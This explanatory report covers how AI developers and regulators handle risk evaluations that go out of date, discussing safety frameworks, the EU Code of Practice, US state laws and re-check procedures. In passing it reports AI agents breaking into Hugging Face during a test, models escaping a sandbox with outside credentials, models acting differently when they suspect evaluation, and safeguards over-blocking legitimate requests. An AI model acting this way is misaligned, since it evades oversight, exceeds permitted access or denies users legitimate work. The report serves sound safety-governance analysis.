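# Releasing AI systems when their risk evaluations are out of date or incomplete

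## Risk evaluations, safety baselines and how they go out of date

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what such systems can do. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models. Before releasing one, a developer runs *risk evaluations*, which are tests or studies of whether an AI system could cause or help cause a specified serious harm, and of how well its safeguards prevent it. For instance, an evaluation might test whether the model could guide someone through making a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. The developer uses these evaluations and other evidence to make a *risk assessment*, an overall judgement that ends by stating whether the risk is acceptable.

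A risk evaluation covers one version of a system, with one set of tools, on one date. Developers then change the version, add tools, learn that a test was poor, or reach the launch date with tests still running. Someone has to decide whether the existing evidence is enough to release the system.

### From training to release

Most large developers have written the process down in a *safety framework*, a published policy that covers thresholds, tests, safeguards and who makes the decisions. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with such a framework. Regulators now build on these policies, notably in the EU's Code of Practice.

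In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer shapes it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. During both stages, the developer saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, and tests several of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates this work well. These are the same model, but Fable is released to the general public with extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is released to vetted users with looser ones. Anthropic sets a model's risk level based on the release candidate and the trend across earlier checkpoints.

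Testers also need a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual safeguards. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will score badly on a virology test, but that score doesn't show what someone who gets past the refusals could learn. Several of the biology results for Mythos 5.1 come from an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, so even on launch day some of the evidence was about a slightly different model.

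Some tests for dangerous abilities are automatic, such as sets of virology questions. Others use expert red teaming, in which specialists try to plan an attack with the model's help and then grade that help. Anthropic's panel grades *uplift*, meaning how much the model adds to what a person could already do, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median grade for Mythos 5.1 was 2, and no expert has yet given a model a 4. Outside groups also run some of the tests. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2, the November successor, before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

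All of these tests depend on *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) and computing time. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe.

Next the developer tests the safeguards: the model's own refusals, the classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), and the limits on who gets access. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get around these protections. Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1, and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless requests in exchange for a wider safety margin.

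The results then go to people who did not run the tests. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the company's periodic risk reports and on the releases that follow from them. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Few companies are this explicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%, and most frameworks left it unclear who has the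 final decision or a veto. The scores are based on company documents, which may not match what companies do.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal use by employees, and external release) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next. Since a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI has repeated the review at each stage.

When a developer releases a model, it publishes a *system card*, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's cards rely on its risk reports, which cover all its models and appear every three to six months. The September card for Mythos 5.1 therefore describes how the new model changes an assessment that covered the company's models as of 15 July.

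### What a result is measured against

A test score means little without a *safety baseline* to compare it with. Developers use three kinds. The first is a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. The second is a *reference model*, an already assessed model whose results a developer uses to argue that another model is no more dangerous. The third is the system's own earlier assessment, which suits a developer who is updating a model and wants to know whether anything got worse.

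The choice of baseline can determine whether a model passes an evaluation. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. Anthropic regards a score of 0.221, the average for human experts, or higher as notable, so the model fails by a wide margin against that fixed threshold. It passes when compared with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already assessed and which scored 0.59, but narrowly fails when compared with Claude Opus 5, which scored 0.55.

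A model's own earlier score can also be an unreliable baseline. Anthropic had just updated the test so that newer models could use their thinking settings. Under the old version, Mythos 5 had scored 0.56 and Opus 5 had scored 0.59. On the updated test Mythos 5 gained 0.03 and Opus 5 lost 0.04, although only the test had changed. Anyone who compared the new model's 0.58 with the old scores would have wrongly placed it above Mythos 5 and below Opus 5. Anthropic does not consider gaps of this size meaningful. That seems right, but it means the comparison can establish only that the three models are about equally good at virology questions and all far above the experts' average. Failing against the fixed mark did not stop the release either. Anthropic treats the model as possibly able to help a person with basic training make a known weapon, and applies the safeguards for that threshold.

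The result of a whole assessment can also depend on which models are used for comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 concludes that the model did not advance the frontier compared with the company's larger models, and that its alignment risk (the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions) was very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

Developers sometimes widen the comparison to everything on the market and assess *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds to what other available systems already pose. Anthropic's policy allows arguments based on marginal risk, but if such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Stelling and colleagues worry that if several companies measure themselves against their competitors, they could all lower their standards.

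Companies mostly define fixed thresholds, the firmest baseline on paper, in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's second biology threshold, for example, concerns whether a model can stand in for scarce human expertise in developing novel weapons. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed such a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the company that Mythos 5.2 falls short of this threshold, but complained that nobody outside could tell what higher number would have changed the answer.

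### Stale, superseded and incomplete evidence

Evidence is *stale* when the system or its setting has changed since the test. For example, a model might pass its cybersecurity tests without web access and then get a browser. Evidence is *superseded* when better tests or new findings exist. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening, because it doubts that a high score means the DNA would work. Evidence is *incomplete* when planned tests are unfinished. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model. Further tests, which it described on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, established that the model had them.

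Superseded evidence is the easiest to miss, because the system itself hasn't changed. On 24 July, Anthropic reasoned in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model showed no new worrying traits and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" because recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. An argument that a model is no worse than Fable 5 depends on the current assessment of Fable 5, and that assessment had lasted a matter of weeks.

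Two tools help a developer notice in time that an assessment is going out of date. A *validity condition* is a stated assumption that must remain true for the assessment to stay valid, such as "the model has no internet access". A *reassessment trigger* is an event, change or date that requires the developer to test or assess again.

### Why evidence about AI ages quickly

A crash test stays informative for as long as the manufacturer builds the car the same way. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, argue that evidence which would last for years in older fields can expire in months or weeks for AI. They put the point as a rule: take a decision only if the confidence that the evidence supports exceeds a minimum fixed beforehand. Without new evidence, confidence decays, roughly as

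Conf(t) ≈ Conf₀ · e^(−λ(t − t₀))

where Conf₀ is the confidence at the time of the assessment, t₀, and λ is the rate of decay. Suppose a developer starts at 0.95 and has set the minimum at 0.80. With λ at 0.005 a month, the assessment lasts about 34 months. With λ at 0.05, it lasts about three and a half. Srivastava and Sah offer the formula as an illustration and have no measured rate for any model. They also note that real decay often comes in jumps, which is a reason not to rely on calendar dates alone.

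The jumps have several sources. Developers often replace and update models. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, among others. Deployed systems also gain tools and responsibilities after their first evaluation, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. More computing time per question, or better scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan, use tools and retry), can improve an unchanged model's performance. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on ability, according to a passage quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's 2025 policy, excerpted in the same comparison, called for a new comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation, even if nothing else had changed. The company used calendar time because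 it had no way to measure the improvements directly.

Users' behavior also changes. They share prompts, find jailbreaks that the testers missed and build their own scaffolding. Some come to trust the system so much that they stop checking its output, which removes a protection that the original assessment may have relied on.

The tests themselves become less informative over time. On a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range of a concern threshold, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because models now score near the top of the test and partly because the targets were simulated people. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), where most tasks could only be solved by escaping. The model used files or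 credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Testing more often only partly solves the problem of outdated evaluations. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days past its three-month deadline, using the extra days to improve its elicitation. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not rush.

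### The cost of a wrong decision in either direction

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its framework is meant to prevent harm on that scale, and no release has caused it. In the smaller July 2026 incident, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. In the terms above, a validity condition ("the sandbox holds") had failed before any release.

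Waiting also has drawbacks, some of them for users. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first Mythos-class model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and delayed general release until it had stronger safeguards. When Fable 5 arrived in June, the company's head of product management told Axios that it was still being "deliberately more conservative" (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), and the safeguards could divert legitimate science and security work to a weaker model. By November, Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally robust. If so, a good share of the earlier blocks did not improve safety.

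Delaying a model's release can leave defenders with security flaws that stay unfixed for longer. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, which the company rates Critical, to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. An attacker with the same model could have found the same flaws, so OpenAI gave it only to vetted customers.

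Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, and OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument is convenient for any company that wants to release, and Anthropic wrote in July that the situation had not yet arisen.

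## What the rules require when an assessment is out of date

Until recently, developers decided for themselves when old evidence was no longer good enough, but legislators have narrowed that freedom. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities, and a Code of Practice explains how. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, but California, New York and Illinois have their own laws. The European rules address outdated evidence directly, while California and New York mostly let the developer decide when a model has changed enough to matter.

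### What the EU Code asks for before and after release

Independent experts wrote the Code for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces clause by clause, covers models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter.

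A company that signs the Code commits to a full assessment before it places a model on the EU market. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Under Measure 1.2, the company does not have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", so it can reuse old evidence. The glossary defines "appropriate" loosely, as suitable and necessary for the purpose of the assessment. It sets no maximum age for a test and does not list the changes that would invalidate one. The developer first decides whether old evidence is still appropriate, and the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, can question that decision afterwards. Signatories must keep a record of their key decisions for that purpose.

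The Code also allows for assessments going out of date. Under Measure 4.1, a developer adds a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to account for capabilities that improve after the assessment, weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The Code doesn't specify how wide the margin should be.

The developer records the outcome in a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify the claim that the risks are acceptable, and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These are in effect validity conditions. If the justification depends on a classifier that blocks virology requests, the developer has to say so in the report. Once a listed condition is met, the developer cannot easily argue that nothing important has happened. But the developer writes the list,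 and if a condition is worded vaguely, it will be hard to tell whether it has been met.

Measure 7.6 sets the general rule for updates. Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or "affordances" (roughly, what it has access to and can act on) have changed materially or will do so, for example through further post-training, new tools or more computing time per answer.
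- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments have undermined the tests, testing methods have materially improved, or something else suggests that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

The clause on better testing methods is unusual because it covers superseded evidence. A developer who learns that a test was poor has to reopen the assessment even if the model has not changed. The clause on incidents extends to similar models from other companies. The Code counts a model as "similar" if the developer assumes, from public or private information, that its capabilities and tendencies are materially the same. An episode like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved OpenAI's agents, could therefore oblige a rival to re-examine its own model.

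The deadline depends on why the assessment is out of date. A developer that discovers a ground for an update has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it. A developer that deliberately changes the model must complete both the full assessment and the updated report before it offers the changed version on the market. This difference makes some sense, because a developer can choose when to change a model but not when it will discover a problem. But a model can stay on the market for an unspecified period while its developer works out whether the old assessment was wrong. Measure 4.2 limits this by requiring the developer to act if the risks are no longer acceptable or foreseeably soon won't be. The developer must then restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

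### The six-month update and its exceptions

Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. This catches changes too gradual for anyone to notice as a single event. Signatories can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an already assessed model for every systemic risk.

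The exception for unchanged models depends only on whether the model has changed. If a model stayed the same for six months while researchers published a much better test of its hacking ability, the six-month rule would not require its developer to do anything. The general rule would still require the developer to respond to the new test, but the developer would first have to notice the test and judge it material.

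The exception for an imminent successor suits companies that release models as often as Anthropic does. Each new model needs its own full assessment, so such a company's strongest model always has a recent assessment. Customers often keep using older models, though, and for those the developer has only the general duty to act when it has grounds.

### Late reports and incidents

Measure 7.7 requires the developer to give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer must also provide any update within five business days of confirming it, and an update is confirmed only once it has the required internal approvals. The developer can't redact these documents unless national security law requires it to.

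A developer can delay a report or an update by up to 15 business days, but only if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report contains the reasons for going ahead, the conditions under which those reasons would fail, how the company made the decision, and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The developer can leave out the test results, the sample outputs, the description of the safeguards and the reports from outside evaluators.

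This allowance covers only paperwork. The developer must still finish the full assessment before release, and the interim report must include a justification based on it. For up to three weeks, however, the model would be on sale while the AI Office had the conclusion without the evidence behind it. The Code comes closest to accepting incomplete evidence in its rules on outside testing. A developer who searches early and still finds no qualified independent evaluator may go ahead without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

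Serious incidents have their own deadlines, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company), ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The first report may be incomplete, as long as the developer records what it doesn't yet know. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

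### Who signed, and what the AI Office can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it assesses and reduces systemic risk. A signatory that misses the six-month update, for example, has not broken the law by that alone, but it has lost its easiest proof of compliance, and the AI Office can ask for another.

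The Act's obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. For newer models, the AI Office can now request information and access for testing, and can require providers to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's alert, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI.

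On its help pages for the Act, the European Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. It began to use those powers within weeks. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests asked about security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, the areas in which an outdated assessment would show. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model.

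On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

The AI Office's capacity may limit enforcement, because someone there has to read the reports closely enough to see that a reused test is no longer "appropriate". When the Code came out, its chairs urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 staff and warned that nobody there was responsible for following developments in frontier AI.

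### State laws in the US

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

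Release is the main trigger for the requirements. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer's published safety framework to describe how the company determines that a model has changed enough to require a new report. A company could set a high threshold and rarely have to produce one. Once it has published that threshold, the state can penalise it for failing to follow it. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The European maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be $600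 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

SB 53 requires little of a developer when its evidence is superseded. If a better test appears but the model stays the same, the developer has deployed nothing new and doesn't have to file a report unless it promised one in its framework. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A system card that was accurate at launch is therefore probably still lawful after its evidence is out of date. A developer that repeated the card's claims a year later, knowing they were no longer true, would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

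Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

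New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same trigger as California's law, in nearly the same words, and also leaves the developer to explain what counts as a substantial modification. It is stricter in other respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*, New York also requires more detailed safety frameworks than California does.

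New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The developer has to renew it every two years, or earlier if that information changes materially. A new jailbreak or a failed evaluation would not make the statement out of date.

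Illinois's governor signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could fill a gap in the California and New York laws, under which no outsider routinely checks whether a company applies its own definition of a substantial change.

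### No approval before release

Under the Code and the California and New York laws, no government has to approve a model before its release. The AI Office receives the Model Report by launch day, or up to 15 business days later. California and New York accept publication on launch day. Regulators can only step in after release, or use what they learn in earlier conversations. Under US medical device law, by contrast, a manufacturer can ask the regulator to authorise a plan for future changes in advance.

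These rules don't set a maximum age for an evaluation either. The California and New York laws don't require a developer to finish every planned test before release. A large developer must summarise the assessments it carried out under its own framework. If that framework allowed release with some tests unfinished, and the company reported this honestly, the company would seem to have complied.

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further. None was law as of 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the newsletter Transformer (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

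Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a government official would decide whether the evidence was recent and complete enough. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards. The July draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), lists much the same dangers as the state laws but adds cyber weapons to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could notice a new tool or an abandoned test without waiting for a report. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

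Government testing in both the US and the UK currently depends on developers' cooperation. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce. Its testers could tell a developer that its evidence was out of date, but they couldn't hold up the release.

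### A model assessed in January gains a tool in April

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code assesses a new frontier model in January 2027 and releases it that month in the EU and the US. The January tests covered a model that could only answer questions. The company wants to add a browser on Monday 19 April so that the model can log into websites and act for its users. It confirms its updated Model Report on Friday 16 April.

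| Rules | Does the browser trigger a duty? | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the change is material; new tools are one of the Code's examples | Complete a full assessment, reusing parts that are still appropriate, and update the Model Report | Before the browser goes live on 19 April; the AI Office gets access to the report by 23 April |
| California SB 53 | Only if the change meets the developer's own definition of "substantially modified" | Publish a transparency report with summaries of the risk assessments | On or before 19 April |
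| New York RAISE Act | The same test as in California | The same kind of report | On or before 19 April |
| Illinois SB 315 | The audit is annual, whether or not the model changes | Undergo an independent audit | From 2028 |
| US federal law | No | Nothing | None |

For the EU, testing would have to begin by about 22 March, earlier than the table suggests, because the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The developer could probably keep its January results on virology questions if the browser adds nothing to the model's knowledge. It could hardly keep those on cyber offence or loss of control, because the model can now act on live websites. If it used the 15-day delay, the full report would reach the AI Office by 14 May, ignoring public holidays, and the interim report would have to arrive without delay.

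If the developer decided that the browser was a minor addition and skipped the April update, it would still owe the AI Office a report in July, six months after the first. The exception for unchanged models would not apply, because it requires that the model's affordances "have not changed", without the word "materially", and a new tool changes them. The developer could use one of the other two exceptions, for instance if it was about to release a stronger model.

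In California and New York, whether the company needs a report before releasing the browser depends on how its framework defines a substantial modification. Under both laws, the compute count for a frontier model includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", which suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of further training. The company could argue that a browser leaves the model itself unchanged. That argument fails if its framework defines substantial modification by new capabilities, and releasing the browser without a report would then risk a penalty in each state. If employees try out the browser in February, the company may also have to cover that in its next summary to California of catastrophic risk from internal use.

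The duties change again if a customer, rather than the developer, connects the model to a browser. Under the Code, a material change in how others integrate the model is still a ground for an update. But because the developer made no deliberate change, it has a reasonable time to complete the update after finding out. California and New York require transparency reports when a frontier developer deploys a model, and here the developer has deployed nothing new.

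Giving a model a browser can also bring it under the European rules. The European Commission says in a list of questions and answers that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in designating it as posing systemic risk. A model that fell outside this group in January could therefore fall inside it after April, and its developer would have no earlier full assessment to update. The Commission describes its thinking on AI agents as preliminary.

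## Checking whether an existing evaluation still holds

The rules mostly leave the developer to judge whether old evidence is still good enough. To do that, it has to compare the system it tested with the system it has now. Developers and safety engineers have each described parts of this check. In order, the steps are:

1. Write down the claim that the old evaluation supported.
2. List the validity conditions on which the claim depends.
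3. Ask whether the model, its tools and computing time, its users, its safeguards, the threats or the tests have changed enough to break any of those conditions.
4. Decide for each result whether to keep it, repeat the test or discard it.

### From the old claim to a decision

In an invented example, a developer has a model attack 40 simulated company networks in March, and the model fails to break into any of them. A useful record of the result would be: "With a command line, no internet access and up to $10 of computing per attempt, the March version cannot break into a network like these on its own." This would be more useful than recording that the model is safe on cybersecurity, which nobody could check later because it leaves out what the developer tested.

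The developer should also record how much the test could show. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for linking test results to release decisions, uses a standard formula for tests in which the dangerous outcome never occurs. After n clean trials, a developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

It takes 29 clean trials to rule out a rate of 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. The 40 failed attacks rule out only success rates above about 7%. These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a new group of customers starts using the model for something else, the old trials may no longer resemble real use, in which case the 7% limit doesn't apply.

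Some validity conditions are already in the claim: the March version, the command line, no internet access, the $10 limit. Others stay unwritten unless someone asks what else had to be true. In the example, the unwritten conditions were that only vetted companies had access, a classifier blocked requests for help with hacking, the simulated networks resembled real ones, and the tasks worked properly. Some developers now write these conditions down. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section for the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control. Anthropic's 2025 policy required staff to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system with its stronger safeguards was still within the accepted range of risk, which makes it possible to monitor whether that condition still holds.

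By September, the developer in the example has changed several things and learned others.

| What to ask about | What has changed since March | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A short fine-tuning run changed the tone of its answers; general test scores stayed the same | Keep the result, after rerunning a few tasks |
| Tools and computing time | The limit rose from $10 to $100 per attempt | Repeat the attacks at the new limit |
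| Users | Access opened from vetted companies to the public | Keep the hacking result; repeat the assessment of who might misuse the model |
| Safeguards | The developer replaced the classifier | Discard the old jailbreak results and test the new classifier |
| Threats | Criminals have started using a method of attack that none of the 40 tasks covers | Keep the result for the older methods; add tasks for the new one |
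| Tests | A researcher found a bug that made six tasks impossible | Discard those six results |

Without the six faulty tasks, 34 clean trials remain, and they rule out only a success rate above about 8%.

The developer can reuse parts of the March assessment to avoid unnecessary work, but not the jailbreak tests, which were run on a classifier it no longer uses. Repeating a test makes sense when the test is sound and only the system has changed. Srivastava would let the developer rely on the old result for the existing service until a stated deadline for the new test, but not for any new decision. A discarded result can't support even the existing service, because it describes something no longer in use or never measured the right thing.

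Evidence that a system is dangerous stays valid longer than evidence that it is safe. If the model had broken into 12 of the networks in March, it would still be true in September that the March version could do so. A failure is weaker evidence of what the model can do, because better prompts or more computing time might have led to success. A developer can also keep a reassuring result after a change that makes the system weaker, such as removing its access to the command line.

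Sometimes the developer can't tell whether a condition still holds, for example because it doesn't know whether users have built better scaffolding than its own testers had. Srivastava proposes marking the claim "unresolved" and not treating unresolved claims as safe.

### Triggers based on events and dates

The developer also needs a rule for when to run the check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine of the twelve frameworks as covering how often to test. A rule can require a check after a specific event, such as a new tool, an incident or a newly published attack, or after a fixed time. The EU Code's grounds for updating a report are events of this kind.

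Event triggers prompt a new check soon after a change and require no work when nothing changes. But they miss events that nobody thought to list, events the developer can't see, and changes that look too small to count. On 19 July 2024, a faulty configuration file update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, use this case to argue that continuous updates without strict change control can cause great harm even when the underlying product has been validated. A trigger that covered only new versions of the program would not have required anyone to check that update.

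Repeating evaluations on fixed dates catches gradual changes that are easy to miss, such as users getting better at prompting. But it can leave other changes untested until the next date. With a six-month interval, a developer could give a model a browser the day after a test and run it for almost half a year on evidence from the model without one. Fixed dates can also force a developer to repeat a test when nothing relevant has changed, and pressure staff to finish by a deadline.

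Anthropic combined the two in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025 and which it has since replaced. Staff first ran a preliminary assessment, on new models and if necessary on existing ones, to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. The model counted as notably more capable if either of these was true:

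- On automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, it had improved by 4x or more in "Effective Compute".
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Otherwise, the policy required no further testing.

Effective Compute expresses an improvement in performance as the amount of extra training compute that would have produced it. A 4x increase means that the new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have with four times as much training compute. The measure therefore counts better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. Anthropic acknowledged that how to measure Effective Compute was an open research question, and said it might switch to another metric.

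Once a model met either condition, staff were supposed to finish the new assessment, ideally within about a month. They also had to forecast informally how much further training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next round. If a model was just below a capability threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x.

Comparing a new model with the last *fully assessed* model prevents small steps from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a developer fully assesses a model and then releases three updates, each with twice the Effective Compute of the one before. The second update already has 4x the Effective Compute of the assessed model, although no update reaches 4x compared with its immediate predecessor.

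However, the 4x trigger might have missed a large gain from post-training or a new tool, because Anthropic planned to track Effective Compute during pretraining. The company would then have had to rely on the six-month trigger or the officer's judgement.

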